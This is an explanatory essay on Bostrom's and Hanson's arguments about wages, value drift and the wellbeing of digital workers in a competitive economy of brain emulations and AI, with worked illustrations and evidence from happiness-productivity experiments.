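# Bostrom's "Would maximally efficient work be fun?": joy and consciousness in an economy of digital workers

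## 1994: Hanson argues that copying minds would push wages to subsistence

In *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book about machines that outthink people, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines an economy in which software minds do nearly all the work and competition determines which minds get made. In the section *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?* he asks whether a typical worker in that economy would suffer or would enjoy working hard. He answers that we do not know, and that the bad possibilities are serious enough to matter.

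The workers he mainly has in mind are emulations, which are working software copies of particular human brains that respond to the world as those people would. Older writing calls them uploads, and the economist Robin Hanson later shortened "emulation" to "em". Nobody has emulated a human brain. According to the Allen Institute, which maps brains, modellers can now simulate the entire nervous systems of some small animals, and simplified brains on the scale of a mammal's.

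The setting is a multipolar scenario, a future in which many advanced agents compete and none is in charge. The opposite is a singleton, a world with one decision-making power at the top, where the outcome depends almost entirely on what that power wants. Economics and evolutionary theory can help predict a multipolar outcome because competition limits what each agent can do. Bostrom (2014) takes his economic model of the multipolar scenario from Hanson, whom he credits with the pioneering work on it. He chose the version with light regulation because it is easiest to analyze with standard economics, and he did not claim it was the most likely or best future.

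### The lawyer and her copies

Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, supposed that designing a human-level AI would be harder than copying a brain. To make a copy, engineers would need good models only of small units such as synapses or cells. They would record the state and connections of every unit in one person's brain and run the resulting model on a computer. Hanson compared this to porting a program to a new machine, which a programmer can do without knowing how the program works. So far, the software that does paid work has been AI built from scratch rather than copied brains. The wage argument still applies, since it requires only a capable worker that anyone with spare hardware can duplicate.

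Hanson imagines an uploaded contract lawyer who is indifferent to whether more people like her exist. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her, which would start from scratch while the original keeps her spouse, job and possessions. Hanson thinks she might well agree if she expects the copy to find its life worth living. The copy can earn a lawyer's wages, so her decision depends on whether those wages, plus interest on any money the copy starts with, would cover some minimum standard of living.

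The sponsor is unnecessary. If wages are far enough above the minimum, a lender can advance the price of the copy's computer and body, and the copy can repay the loan and still prefer existing to not existing. A shortage of savings therefore does not limit copying while wages are high. Lawyers who accept this reasoning keep making copies until the wage drops to the lowest income at which they would make one.

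To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each lawyer earns 100 divided by the square root of the number of lawyers at work, and running a copy costs 10, including loan payments. Another copy is profitable as long as the wage is above 10, so copying continues until there are 100 lawyers. If the number starts at one and doubles every week, that takes a little under seven weeks. The wage formula follows from a total output of 200 times the square root of the number of lawyers, because a competitive employer pays each worker what the last one hired adds to output. The rest of the output goes to the owners of the land, buildings and equipment.

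| Week (illustration) | Lawyers | Wage of each | All wages | Owners' income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 4 | 50 | 200 | 200 |
| 4 | 16 | 25 | 400 | 400 |
| 6 | 64 | 12.5 | 800 | 800 |
| 6.6 | 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Hanson grants that most lawyers might refuse to copy themselves, but this does little to protect the wage, because a handful of willing lawyers can fill the whole market with copies. He adds in a footnote that there must be enough willing copiers that they cannot conspire to keep wages up. In the invented example, a single family of copies with the market to itself would do best to stop at 25 members, who would each earn 20 and clear 10 above their costs. One rival family is enough to push the total past 25 if the two cannot agree on how many copies to make, since every copy the rival adds still earns more than it costs.

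Hanson also listed things that would slow the process. Early uploads would lack ordinary bodies, so he thought janitors would be safe for longer than programmers. People learn most jobs by working beside others, and a large family of near-identical minds might do badly at creative work.

### Selection for minds that accept the terms

Copying also changes who the lawyers are. Suppose one lawyer refuses to make copies that would earn less than 25, while another will accept earnings as low as 10. The first stops copying once 16 lawyers are at work, but the second continues until there are 100, so at least 84 of them are her copies. If this happens in every trade, the workforce comes to consist of minds that, in Hanson's phrase, value life "even when life is hard or short". He expected the few early uploads with the most extreme values to shape the whole population. Investors would speed this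 up by looking for such people in advance, because they make the safest borrowers.

Hanson also expected attitudes to death to change. A copy made for a risky venture might run out of money and lose its hardware. Some people would regard that as dying, and others as something like forgetting a party where they were drunk. He expected selection to favour the second group, because they can take profitable gambles that the first group declines.

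How much selection this requires depends on how many people are already willing. In a 2015 comment on *Superintelligence 18*, a post in an online reading group on Bostrom's book, Hanson wrote that what matters is whether people would create copies knowing that those copies will earn low wages. If a large fraction would, little selection is needed. In the same comment, he objected to treating poverty as a kind of slavery.

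Wages would stop falling early if no capable upload thought a copy worth making at the going rate, but Hanson doubted that this reluctance would survive selection. Otherwise wages would fall to subsistence, where any further cut in living standards would reduce a worker's output so much that the worker could not afford even the lower standard. Subsistence in this sense can include some comfort, because uploads would lose only the frills that don't pay for themselves. Hanson did not expect uploads to become as poor as possible, because evolution would favour the lineages that earn the best long-run return on their investments, and he thought leisure might be a profitable investment.

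Hanson's 1994 argument doesn't establish how the surviving minds would feel. A mind might agree to be copied at a wage of 10 because it would be content with that life, but people also accept hard lives out of stubbornness or fear of death. Hanson has since argued that ems would find their lives good, but the 1994 mechanism selects for consent and productivity, so it would favor happiness only if happier minds were more likely to consent or more productive.

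### The Malthusian condition and the modern exception

In what economists call a Malthusian condition, after Thomas Malthus, population grows until average income is only enough to survive and reproduce. Bostrom treats this as humanity's normal state for most of its history. The population rose about a thousandfold over 9,000 years, and for nearly all of that time better techniques led to more people but left the average person about as poor as before. Plagues and wars raised survivors' incomes for a while, but the survivors then brought up more children and the gain disappeared.

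The lawyers are in the same position. If an invention doubles the wage, however many lawyers there are, copying resumes until there are 400 lawyers earning 10 each. If their number doubles every week, wages are back to 10 in two weeks.

Since the Industrial Revolution, average incomes have risen far above subsistence, partly because people reproduce slowly enough for the economy to grow faster than the population. In the lawyers' example, productivity has to rise by about 41% (the square root of two) each time the workforce doubles to keep the wage steady. If the population doubles every 25 years, productivity has to grow by about 1.4% a year, which industrial economies have often managed. If the workforce doubles every week, productivity has to grow by about 41% a week.

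The other reason is that people do not want as many children as they could support. Our ancestors evolved a sex drive, which was enough before contraception, but humans have not yet had time to evolve a direct desire for the largest possible family. Such a desire would spread if present conditions lasted. Bostrom (2009) points to the Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect whose women bear nine children on average and whose numbers have grown despite many defections, and writes that under unchanged conditions Malthus "would eventually be vindicated." Hanson had made the same argument in 1994, and he considered Europe's falling populations a temporary aberration.

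Software removes both protections. A new human worker takes fifteen to thirty years to raise and train, while a copied worker is ready at once, and a population of digital minds could double in minutes until it had filled the available computers. After that, as *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* also notes, the limit is hardware, so the population grows as fast as factories can build machines to run it. The weekly doubling in the example is a guess at that pace. Hanson has extrapolated from earlier jumps in economic growth to a world economy that doubles about every two weeks, and the lawyers' total output doubles at the same rate, so the guess is not extreme by the standards of this literature. Software also removes the lag in human preferences, because a copy inherits its original's values almost perfectly and a taste for copying can therefore spread through the population within a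 few rounds.

### Free copying, light regulation, secure property

The argument assumes that people may copy minds freely and that the state does little to stop wages from falling. James Hughes, a bioethicist, criticized Hanson on this point in his book *Citizen Cyborg*, and the two debated it by email in *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (2007). Hughes called the scenario a "dismal, elitist utopia". He argued that a democracy could extend today's minimum wages and limits on working hours to uploads. He also argued that it could limit copying, because people who do not yet exist have no right to come into existence.

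Hanson replied that economists usually model the case with little regulation first because it is the simplest, and then vary it. He was not recommending light regulation, but he doubted that regulation could raise upload wages very much. Suppose that an upload costs $1 a year to run and that the law sets a wage of $100. An entrepreneur who needs 10,000 employees must pay $1,000,000 a year. If he secretly runs 10,000 copies of himself instead, he pays $10,000 plus the cost of hiding the computers, and the copies are unlikely to report him. To stop him, inspectors in every country would have to check every computer able to run an upload at a competitive cost. Hughes agreed that this would take global governance. Unlike Hanson, he thought it was worth doing and expected cheaper surveillance to make it less burdensome.

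Hanson and Hughes ended up closer on the economics than the tone of their exchange suggests. Both accepted that wages far above the cost of a copy would mean far fewer copies. Hanson, unlike Hughes, counted that as a serious loss, because he thinks it is good to create lives worth living. The wage argument is best read as a conditional claim that wages fall to about what a copy costs to run if copying is cheap and no authority with worldwide reach restricts it.

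Who gains depends on who holds secure property. In the table, the owners' income rises tenfold while each lawyer's wage falls to a tenth. Hanson concluded that people who never upload could stop working and still grow richer if they held a broad range of assets, including shares in the firms that lend to uploads. Those who own little besides their ability to work would lose badly. He preferred taxing uploads and copies to banning them, with the proceeds going to the losers, but noted that, counted per copy, such a tax takes from the poor to give to the relatively rich. Bostrom compares workers to horses. The United States had about 26 million horses in 1915 and 2 million by the early 1950s, after cars and tractors had taken over their work. Unlike people, horses owned no capital to fall back on.

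A clan of copies can stay rich indefinitely if its numbers grow more slowly than its wealth and nobody redistributes that wealth to clans that copy without limit. Bostrom concludes that such redistribution would bring everyone closer to subsistence.

### Wages under AGI

Economists have recently returned to the wage claim, with AI in place of uploads. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Barnett (2025) defines artificial general intelligence as technology that can substitute for human workers in every task. He writes output as Y = A L^a K^b, where L is labour, K is capital and A is the level of technology. The wage is then a A L^(a−1) K^b, which falls as L grows if nothing else changes. The lawyers' example sets a to one half and holds K and A fixed.

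In practice K and A would not stay fixed, and Barnett spends most of the analysis on what happens when they change. If capital grows in step with labour and nothing else is scarce, wages hold steady. If AGI speeds up invention enough, wages rise, and he finds it plausible that they would keep rising for many years. He doubts this could last, because technology has physical limits. Productivity growth of only 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per unit of input by about 10^129, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once invention slows, each additional worker adds less because land and energy are still scarce. The wage then falls to the cost of maintaining the cheapest adequate worker, probably a machine that needs less energy than a person does.

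Barnett guesses that the chance of human wages crashing below human subsistence is about 1 in 3 within 20 years and 2 in 3 within 100. He says several things could hold human wages up, including protective regulation, customers who prefer human service and distrust of machines in management. Most of these would not help a digital worker, because its competitors are copies of itself.

*Superintelligence 17*, another post from the reading group, quotes the economist Tyler Cowen as a dissenter. Cowen expects smart machines always to complement people, and he appeals to comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain from trade even when one is better at everything. Barnett seems right to answer that comparative advantage guarantees that some trade is worth making but sets no lower limit on wages.

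*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* also finds that wages may rise forever if automation proceeds slowly enough, but collapse if machines come to do every task. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) finds that wages converge to the opportunity cost of the computing resources required for the work, meaning what those computers could earn in their next best use. For a digital worker, this is the rent on its own hardware. If computers are scarce, the rent and the wage both rise, but the increase goes to whoever owns the machines.

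Hanson's and Barnett's forecasts therefore differ mostly on timing. Hanson expected wages to fall soon after the first uploads, because copying would outpace everything else, while Barnett allows for a long period when capital and invention keep up. Barnett also stresses that low wages need not make humans miserable, since they could live on dividends, welfare payments or charity. A copy made on credit has no dividends and, under light regulation, cannot count on welfare payments. It must live on its wage, which at subsistence buys only what keeps it running and working well.

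## 2004 to 2014: from mindless outsourcing to a "Disneyland with no children"

The uploads in Hanson's 1994 article lose some comforts to competition but remain recognisable people. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, asked whether competition could go further and eliminate enjoyment, or even consciousness. A mind is conscious if it has subjective experiences.

Bostrom was arguing against what he calls the Panglossian view, after the optimistic tutor in Voltaire's *Candide*. On this view, we can trust evolution to keep producing good things because it has already produced minds, language and reason. He replies that this record may owe a lot to luck. If life died out early on 99.9% of the planets where it arose, observers on the remaining 0.1% would still look back on a long history of progress. Even a dependable trend can end, and he describes two ways this one might end while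 life keeps becoming more complex and intelligent.

### The mindless outsourcers

In one scenario, some people upload their minds and make many copies of themselves. Researchers then learn to isolate single abilities in an uploaded mind as modules and connect them to modules from other minds. The modules may need training before they can work together. Modules that follow a common standard cooperate more easily and earn more, so the standard spreads.

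Uploads now begin cognitive outsourcing, in which they hand parts of their thinking to specialised modules that do it more cheaply. They first buy arithmetic for their accounts, then language. Finally, they buy decisions about their own lives from executive modules, which scan an upload's goals and manage its assets accordingly. Uploads that insist on doing their own thinking, whom Bostrom compares to people who knit their own cardigans, are less efficient than their competitors and lose out over time.

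Outsourcing is worthwhile only if it saves more computing time than passing the work back and forth takes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an upload spends 5 units of computing time on its accounts and a module would need 1. If translating the problem and checking the answer takes 2 units, outsourcing saves 2. If that takes 6, the upload is better off doing its own accounts. Economists have long used similar reasoning to explain why firms do some jobs themselves and outsource others, and Bostrom points to that literature as relevant background.

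Bostrom grants that human-sized bundles of abilities might be the most efficient. A mathematics module might have to fit a particular language module, and both might have to fit the same executive module, so standardized modules would hardly work. But he sees no compelling reason to be confident of this. Human abilities may be bundled as they are only because of the limits of neurons. A brain cannot copy one of its modules at will or exchange large amounts of data with another brain, but software could do both.

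Bostrom then asks whether the resulting systems would matter morally. A corporation is more complex than a person, yet most people think it has no experiences beyond those of its members, and they close it down without regret when it stops being useful. Similarly, a surgeon wrongs no one by removing a diseased module from a patient's brain. He thinks most of us would value a strange new system as complex as a brain only if we thought it capable of conscious experience. He has no objection to machines replacing biological humans, provided the machines are conscious and their welfare matters.

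The weakest step in the scenario is the one from outsourcing to the loss of consciousness. A person who buys a calculator does not become less conscious, and an upload that outsources its arithmetic need not either. The danger is greatest once the executive module has taken over the decisions, because the upload's conscious mind then costs money to run and contributes nothing customers will pay for. People today cannot outsource this much of themselves, but *Technology will destroy human nature* (Sotala, 2012) lists that inability among the human limits that technology may remove.

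### All work and no fun

In the other scenario, minds remain conscious, but their fitness might depend entirely on what Bostrom calls "non-stop high-intensity drudgery", repetitive work aimed at improving the eighth decimal place of some measure of output. Humour, love, games, art, friendship and sport would become rare or disappear, because minds that spent time on them would fall behind.

Yet evolution has already produced a species that dances and tells jokes. Modern comfort can't explain this, since our Pleistocene ancestors did many of the same things. Bostrom considers the theory that such behaviour looks wasteful but signals quality because it is hard to fake. Only a fit peacock can sustain an extravagant tail, and peahens have evolved to find such tails attractive. Digital minds might likewise keep making music, or even stay conscious, to advertise their other qualities.

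He cannot rule this out, but he doubts it. Many displays in nature attract mates, but uploads reproduce by copying. Advanced agents may also have less wasteful ways to prove their worth. A signal has to be hard to fake, but an honest sender may be able to produce it easily. Professional lenders already rely more on bank statements than on a borrower's Rolex, and an auditor might be able to inspect an upload's mind directly. *Superintelligence* adds that auditors could also check a mind's track record or test it in simulated environments.

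Even if display survives, it may be worth little in itself. Future displays might as easily resemble a toad's croak as a nightingale's song. Bostrom gives the example of the Kwakiutl, a people of the Pacific Northwest whose rival chiefs publicly destroyed large amounts of wealth at potlatch ceremonies. He also mentions the pursuit of fashion and the posturing that leads to gang violence.

The point about audits is the most damaging of these because it applies to any behaviour whose main use is to prove something, and it gets stronger as minds become easier to inspect. It does not apply to pastimes with other uses, such as play, which the 2014 book discusses. Play mainly teaches young animals skills they will need later. A copied worker has less need of it because it starts with an adult's skills.

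### Two senses of "outcompeted"

Bostrom uses the term "eudaemonic agents" for agents that stay conscious and keep doing things for their own sake. They might lose their resources to more efficient rivals and die out, as species often do. Or they might survive, and even grow richer, while their share of the world's wealth shrinks towards zero.

An example with invented numbers shows how both halves of that last outcome can be true. Two groups each start with one unit of wealth and earn 3% a year. One group reinvests everything, so its wealth grows at 3%. The other, the eudaemonic group, spends a third of its income on things it enjoys, so its wealth grows at 2%.

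| Year (illustration) | Eudaemonic group | Reinvesting group | Eudaemonic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 100 | 7.2 | 19.2 | 27% |
| 250 | 141 | 1,619 | 8% |
| 500 | 19,956 | 2.62 million | 0.8% |

After 500 years the eudaemonic group holds under 1% of total wealth, although it is about 20,000 times richer than when it started and nobody has robbed it. Bostrom calls this kind of outcome a disaster because of the lost opportunity. Space, sunlight and matter are limited, and he compares the fitness-maximisers to a fire that consumes what eudaemonic agents would have put to better use. Suppose total wealth can never exceed the 2.64 million units that the two groups hold in year 500. Without competition, the eudaemonic group would have reached that ceiling about 250 years later. It has therefore lost more than 99% of the wealth it could eventually have had.

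Someone who counts only harm to existing agents might find this outcome tolerable, since every member of the eudaemonic group may be living well. Bostrom also questions whether the group could stay safe in the long run. In the illustration, the group would have to defend its property against a rival about 130 times as rich.

### Changing what is fit

The most direct remedy would be to stop fitness-maximising agents from arising. An upload could catch copying errors by checking each copy against the original before running it, but minds can also acquire new goals when they learn, upgrade themselves or combine modules. Preventing that might require a completely static society. Bostrom adds that some people alive today would gladly make many copies of themselves and give up leisure to get ahead, and he sees no way to make them disappear that is both practical and ethical.

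Bostrom proposes changing the conditions of competition so that eudaemonic agents are fit. A government could tax outsourcing and subsidise eudaemonic minds. This would cost less than a ban, because firms could still outsource the tasks where it saves the most. In the illustration, the two groups start with equal wealth, and a yearly levy of 0.5% on the reinvesting group's wealth, paid to the eudaemonic group, would make both grow at 2.5% a year. The aim is to protect a niche for eudaemonic agents. Other agents could still be useful to them. For example, robots that own property and feel nothing might add to the total resources available.

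Bostrom gives three reasons why a free market might not protect eudaemonic agents on its own. Richer rivals could rob them or lobby for unfair laws. The agents' values might drift, or their descendants might not share those values. And the survival of eudaemonic life is a public good, so even if a million people want it, each has little reason to pay for it, because one person's contribution makes almost no difference.

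A single country cannot solve the problem for long. If one country imposes the levy and grows at 2.5%, while a rival of equal size reinvests everything and grows at 3%, the rival will be about 11 times as rich after 500 years. Selection would then act on countries instead of individuals. A country that foresees this might drop the policy immediately. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control evolution in the long run, because it has no outside competitors. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance or even a moral code that enforces itself. He warns that creating one would carry its own risks, including permanent global oppression.

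One commenter on *Superintelligence 18* proposed to avoid this by counting each family of copies as a single citizen, with a fixed vote and a basic income, so that a family that copied itself freely would only dilute its own share. Another commenter replied that less efficient families would still have to defend their shares against more efficient ones, and that any authority strong enough to guarantee those shares would amount to a singleton.

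In *On Evolved Values*, Hanson objects to using a strong civilisation-wide government to stop values from evolving. He thinks such a civilisation would risk rotting while it clung to its old values, and that the policy would work only until the civilisation met expanding aliens. Stagnation is a stronger objection to a ban on new kinds of agent than to taxes and subsidies, since a singleton could allow experiments and step in only when one became dangerous. Hanson also allows that maximising reproduction may serve other values under some conditions, but he doubts that anyone could maintain those conditions for very long.

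### Compete now, enjoy later

The eudaemonic group in the illustration falls behind because it spends resources on enjoyment along the way. It could instead reinvest everything for 500 years, end up with half of the total, and enjoy it afterwards. The researcher Carl Shulman makes this argument about space settlement in *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading* (2012). He imagines Eudaimonians, who want to fill star systems with happy people, racing against Locusts, who want only to spread as fast as possible. The Eudaimonians can send out nearly the same self-copying probes as the Locusts, with an added instruction to start producing welfare once the race is over.

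Shulman suggests that the instruction might increase the data a probe carries by a billionth and slow its travel by a trillionth. By the time the Locusts have covered 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians are a hundredth of a light-year behind. Distant galaxies are receding too fast for anyone to reach, so the race ends before so small a lag can matter, though it would eventually be decisive in an endless universe.

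The plan fails if the savers stop wanting what they were saving for. Suppose they start with half of all wealth, and every year 1% of what they hold passes permanently to agents who will never stop reinvesting. After 500 years the savers hold about 0.3% of the total, which is less than if they had enjoyed themselves all along. If only 0.01% passes each year, they keep about 95% of their half. To keep 99% of it over 10 billion years, they could lose no more than about one part in a trillion each year.

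Shulman answers that computers can compare redundant copies and correct errors, which makes mutation far rarer than in living things. This is a good answer for a probe that runs a fixed program, but a weaker one for an economy of digital workers, who have to retrain and upgrade themselves to stay competitive, because error correction does not prevent the changes that come from learning. Bostrom suggests a safeguard he calls a safety pact, in which an upload gives a trusted copy of itself the power to reverse any change the copy judges to be for the worse. Such safeguards take resources, and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) points out in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* that rivals who do not mind if their values drift can save those resources.

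Carlsmith discusses a general form of Shulman's argument, which he calls the strategy-stealing assumption, a term from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. It holds that agents with good values can copy whatever works for their rivals. Locusts might be an exception, because they might burn up a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. That makes no sense to anyone who wanted to use the galaxy, and locusts have no interest in a deal to stop. Shulman had replied to a similar worry by saying that the Eudaimonians would also burn resources as long as this increased the total they could eventually turn into good lives, and would cut back as unclaimed territory ran out. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk guessed that leaving locusts unchecked would lose about 20% of the expected value of the future, and wanted serious precautions in case defence in space proves too weak against attack.

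Waiting does little for the workers even if it succeeds, because during the race they live as competition requires, whether they enjoy it or not. When a commenter on Shulman's post worried that the probes might suffer, the reply was that probes are mostly engines, fuel and shielding, with little room for computation. An economy of digital workers is largely computation, so the workers' experience could outweigh everything else for as long as the race lasts.

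### What the 2014 book adds

*Superintelligence* reuses both scenarios, often in the same words. Arithmetic-Modules Inc. becomes Gauss-Modules, Inc., and a firm called Coleridge Conversations supplies eloquence. Human-like minds dissolve like bouillon cubes into "an algorithmic soup". The book also repeats the caveat about human-sized bundles.

The book's main addition is a shorter route to the same result. In the 2004 scenario, the economy starts with conscious uploads and gradually loses them. The book also considers AI built from scratch, which might be organised so differently from a brain that it was never conscious. Bostrom adds that pleasure and pain might vanish even if consciousness remained, because a complex artificial agent might work better with an explicit representation of its goals than with a system of rewards.

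In 2004 Bostrom called a world of brilliant machines without any being whose welfare matters "an uninhabited society". His 2014 book repeats the phrase and also calls such a society a "Disneyland with no children" (some copies print "without children"). The image illustrates his argument without adding a step to it. It shows why he does not count economic growth as success in itself, since an economy could produce technological marvels with nobody there to enjoy them.

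In both works, Bostrom claims only that this could happen. The essay says there is no strong reason either for or against assuming that the default course of evolution is dystopian. An endnote in the book says it is hard to tell whether the future systems would be conscious, partly because we do not know what would evolve and partly because which kinds of structure have experiences is still disputed. The empty Disneyland would come about only if competition continued without a singleton to restrain it, human-like minds were less efficient than the alternatives, and those alternatives lacked consciousness. Bostrom does not assign a probability to any of these conditions.

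## 2014: Bostrom asks which mood makes the most productive worker

The first digital workers in Bostrom's 2014 account are emulations that can feel, and he expects any loss of consciousness to come later. He therefore also asks what their working lives would be like, which depends partly on which minds employers would choose to copy.

### A worker who lasts a day

A firm can add copies of a digital worker when demand rises and delete them when it falls. Deleting workers can save money even when demand is steady. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an emulation tires as a person does, working for 12 hours and then resting for 12. If the firm keeps it running, 24 hours of computing produce 12 hours of work. If the firm instead replaces the tired copy with the rested version it saved that morning, the same computing produces 24 hours of work. Bostrom thinks many digital workers might live for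 only one day of their own time.

Deleting a copy erases its memories of the day, so the method doesn't work for jobs such as writing a book. But a trained shop assistant may need to remember new information for only twenty minutes. Bostrom expects employers to keep some emulations running for years, with coaches and performance evaluators. The best would serve as templates for millions of fresh copies a day, so even a slightly better template would be worth a great deal.

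A typical copy wakes up rested and impatient to start work. It remembers graduating top of its class, taking a holiday, sleeping well and listening to a rousing speech. It is not much troubled that it will be deleted that evening, because employers would not have chosen templates whose fear of death made them less productive. In sensitive jobs, employers might also reset copies often so that none has time to plot against them.

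### Why freedom would change little

Bostrom doubts that it matters much whether these workers are slaves or free, for two reasons. A free worker on a subsistence wage has nothing left after paying for necessities, and neither does a slave whose owner pays for them. If the law pushed wages higher, investors would copy "voluntary slaves", workers who willingly accept subsistence pay and might even hand any surplus back to their owners.

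Bostrom considers the objection that such devotion would be hard to engineer. He replies that by then researchers would presumably have learned how to give machines chosen motives. With emulations, investors might achieve much of this devotion just by selecting from existing human characters.

In the comments on *Superintelligence 18*, Hanson called it fanciful that workers would be selected for donating their wages. A later comment correctly added that workers near subsistence have little to donate, but Bostrom brings in the donations only for the case where regulation keeps wages up. Another commenter argued that consent would be easy to get, because some egoists do not identify with their copies and would agree to be copied with almost no assurances about how the copies would live. These egoists would be consenting to work that their copies would have to do.

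Bostrom's comparison is sound for income, but it leaves out the freedom to stop, which would matter a great deal to a suffering worker.

### From the worker's mood to the owner's profit

Bostrom begins by setting aside our own reactions. A digital worker that has been heavily selected may not mind working constantly and never seeing its family again, even though most people would hate it.

He gives a little more weight to surveys of human happiness. Most people worldwide call themselves "quite happy" or "very happy", and the average rating is 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4. When researchers ask how often people have recently had various good and bad feelings, the net score is about 0.52 on a scale from –1 to 1. People in richer countries tend to be modestly happier.

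These figures describe life in general, although Bostrom introduces them as evidence about working hours. People are less happy when they are working. *Does Employee Happiness Have an Impact on Productivity?* (Bellet, De Neve and Ward, 2022) cites research that ranks work among the unhappiest things people do in countries such as the United States and Britain.

Bostrom does not rely much on the surveys. Emulations might work far harder than people do, but they might also be free of hunger and disease. He thinks both points matter much less than engineers' ability to adjust an emulation's hedonic tone (how pleasant or unpleasant its experience is) with the digital equivalent of drugs or neurosurgery. We could then infer little about how an emulation felt from its circumstances. In a lightly regulated economy, the owners of capital would choose whichever hedonic tone earned the highest return,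 so the workers' happiness would depend on which moods were most productive.

Bostrom argues that if people in most times and occupations have been at least moderately happy, there is some reason to presume that the most productive workers would be happy too, since moderate happiness may help minds like ours to function. He considers this presumption weak, because what helped hunter-gatherers on the savanna may not help modified minds in virtual reality.

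He also suggests that cheerfulness may have evolved partly as a signal. People who seemed to be flourishing would have been more popular, so evolution may have made us more cheerful than we needed to be for practical purposes. An employer who can inspect a worker directly has no use for the signal and might remove the extra cheerfulness. Bostrom offers this only as a possibility, but it weakens the inference that cheerfulness helps people work, because people could have evolved to be cheerful even if it only helped them make friends.

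### How a small difference sets everyone's mood

Bostrom asks what would happen if "glad souls dissipate more energy than glum ones". Joyful workers might be prone to flights of fancy that most employers do not want, while sullen or anxious ones might get on with the job and make fewer mistakes. In the table's invented example, an employer can choose between two templates.

| Template (illustration) | Output per worker | Computing per worker | Output per unit of computing |
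|---|---|---|---|
| Anxious | 97 | 9 | 10.8 |
| Cheerful | 100 | 10 | 10.0 |
| Cheerful, if cheer raises output to 112 | 112 | 10 | 11.2 |

The cheerful worker in the second row produces more than the anxious one but uses more computing. An owner with 9,000 units of computing can run 1,000 anxious workers, who produce 97,000, or 900 cheerful ones, who produce 90,000. The owner therefore fills every machine with anxious workers, without wishing them any harm. If each cheerful worker produced 112 instead of 100, the 900 would produce 100,800 and the owner would choose them instead. The two options are equal when each cheerful worker produces just under 108.

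A free worker could not avoid this by choosing to stay cheerful. Once anxious workers produce 10.8 per unit of computing, competition among employers pushes hardware rent towards 10.8, which is more than a cheerful worker who produces 10 can pay.

The owner's calculation also leaves out how bad the anxiety is. Mild unease and constant dread give the same result if they produce the same output at the same cost. A small levy might be enough to correct the result, however. In the example, a levy of 7.5% on the output of anxious workers would leave their owner with slightly less than 10 per unit of computing, so cheerful workers would be more profitable. The government would need some way to check the workers' moods, and competition from other countries would weaken the levy, as it would any such policy.

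### The treadmill and the palace

To show how bad things could get, Bostrom describes a runner on a steep treadmill, with a pounding heart and aching muscles, who wishes they had not been born. A timer shows that the runner's next break is more than 49 years away and will also be their death.

This runner is an unusual digital worker, since most jobs would favour either rest or frequent replacement. But shorter lives would not remove the suffering. If a fresh copy took over every morning, the copies would together still spend 49 years running on the treadmill.

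Bostrom's other scenario is close to paradise. Emulations need not suffer injury or illness, and because virtual scenery is cheap, they could work in mountaintop palaces or beside azure lagoons. A commenter on *Superintelligence 18* objected that workers who enjoy such luxuries would lose out to workers indifferent to them if the luxuries were at all distracting. The reply was that surroundings can be luxurious without being distracting. Bostrom puts more weight on the worker's state of mind. If the most productive state in most jobs is "one of joyful eagerness", he thinks the whole era could be "quite paradisiacal".

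Bostrom says that we cannot rule out the bad picture, which might be far worse than the poverty of earlier Malthusian societies, but he does not say which picture is more likely. He adds in a note that an outcome could be deeply objectionable even if every worker were constantly pleased with it, though the reasons differ between moral theories.

Because the outcome is uncertain, Bostrom recommends that somebody keep the power to intervene if things start to go badly. He says there should perhaps also be a way to escape into death if life becomes permanently worse than not existing.

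The escape hatch, a worker's option to end its own life, has two weaknesses when workers can be copied. The employer can start the same template again after a worker ends its life, so the worker's choice would also have to restrict the employer's use of the template. Employers would also prefer templates that never use the option, and a mind can want to stay alive without enjoying its life. The power to intervene is the better protection because it doesn't depend on what workers are willing to say or do, provided that whoever holds it can find out how they feel.

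### What experiments on people have found

Psychologists and economists have tested whether people work better in a good mood. In *Happiness and Productivity*, Sgroi (2015) describes experiments that he ran with Andrew Oswald and Eugenio Proto on more than 700 people at the University of Warwick. Students had ten minutes to add up as many sets of five two-digit numbers as they could, and the more they got right, the more they earned.

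The first experiment had 276 participants. Those who had just watched ten minutes of comedy got over 10% more sums right than those who had not. They attempted more sums but were not significantly more accurate. A second experiment tracked the mood of 104 people and found that the comedy raised it by about one point on a seven-point scale. In a third, 74 students given chocolate, fruit and drinks outperformed 74 who got nothing by almost 20%. Food and drink may help for reasons other than mood, so the comedy results are better evidence of mood's effect.

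In the fourth experiment, students who had been through a bereavement or a serious illness in the family were less happy and less productive, and the effect lasted about two years. Researchers cannot assign such events at random, so this is weaker evidence that unhappiness itself lowered productivity.

Bellet and colleagues followed 1,793 telesales workers at 11 British Telecom call centres and asked them every week how happy they were. They used the weather to separate the effect of mood on sales from the effect of sales on mood. Gloomy skies made workers less happy, more so in glass towers than in buildings with hardly any windows. Customers called from all over the country, so the weather at a call centre was unlikely to affect their moods. A one-point rise in workers' happiness on a 0-to-10 scale led to about three more sales a week, a 12% gain on an average of 25.

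Happier workers mainly turned more of their calls into sales. The effect was strong when persuading customers to renew contracts and negligible when taking routine orders. This difference fits Bostrom's doubts better than the headline figure does, because an economy of digital workers might contain a lot of routine work and relatively few human customers to persuade.

Coviello, Deserranno and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of mood and worker incentives on workplace productivity*, found the opposite in nine American call centres with 2,720 workers. They measured mood on a scale from 1 to 5, and used rain and local sports results to estimate its effect. A one-point improvement in mood cut the calls a worker handled by about 1.1 an hour, from an average of 7.1. Workers in a better mood spent more time off the phone, and their customers were no more satisfied.

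The size of this effect is uncertain. Rain lowered mood by only about 0.04 points, so the estimate for a one-point change is extrapolated from a very small one, and its margin of error spans about 0.2 to 1.9 calls an hour. The direction of the effect is better supported, since the estimates based on rain and sport were similar.

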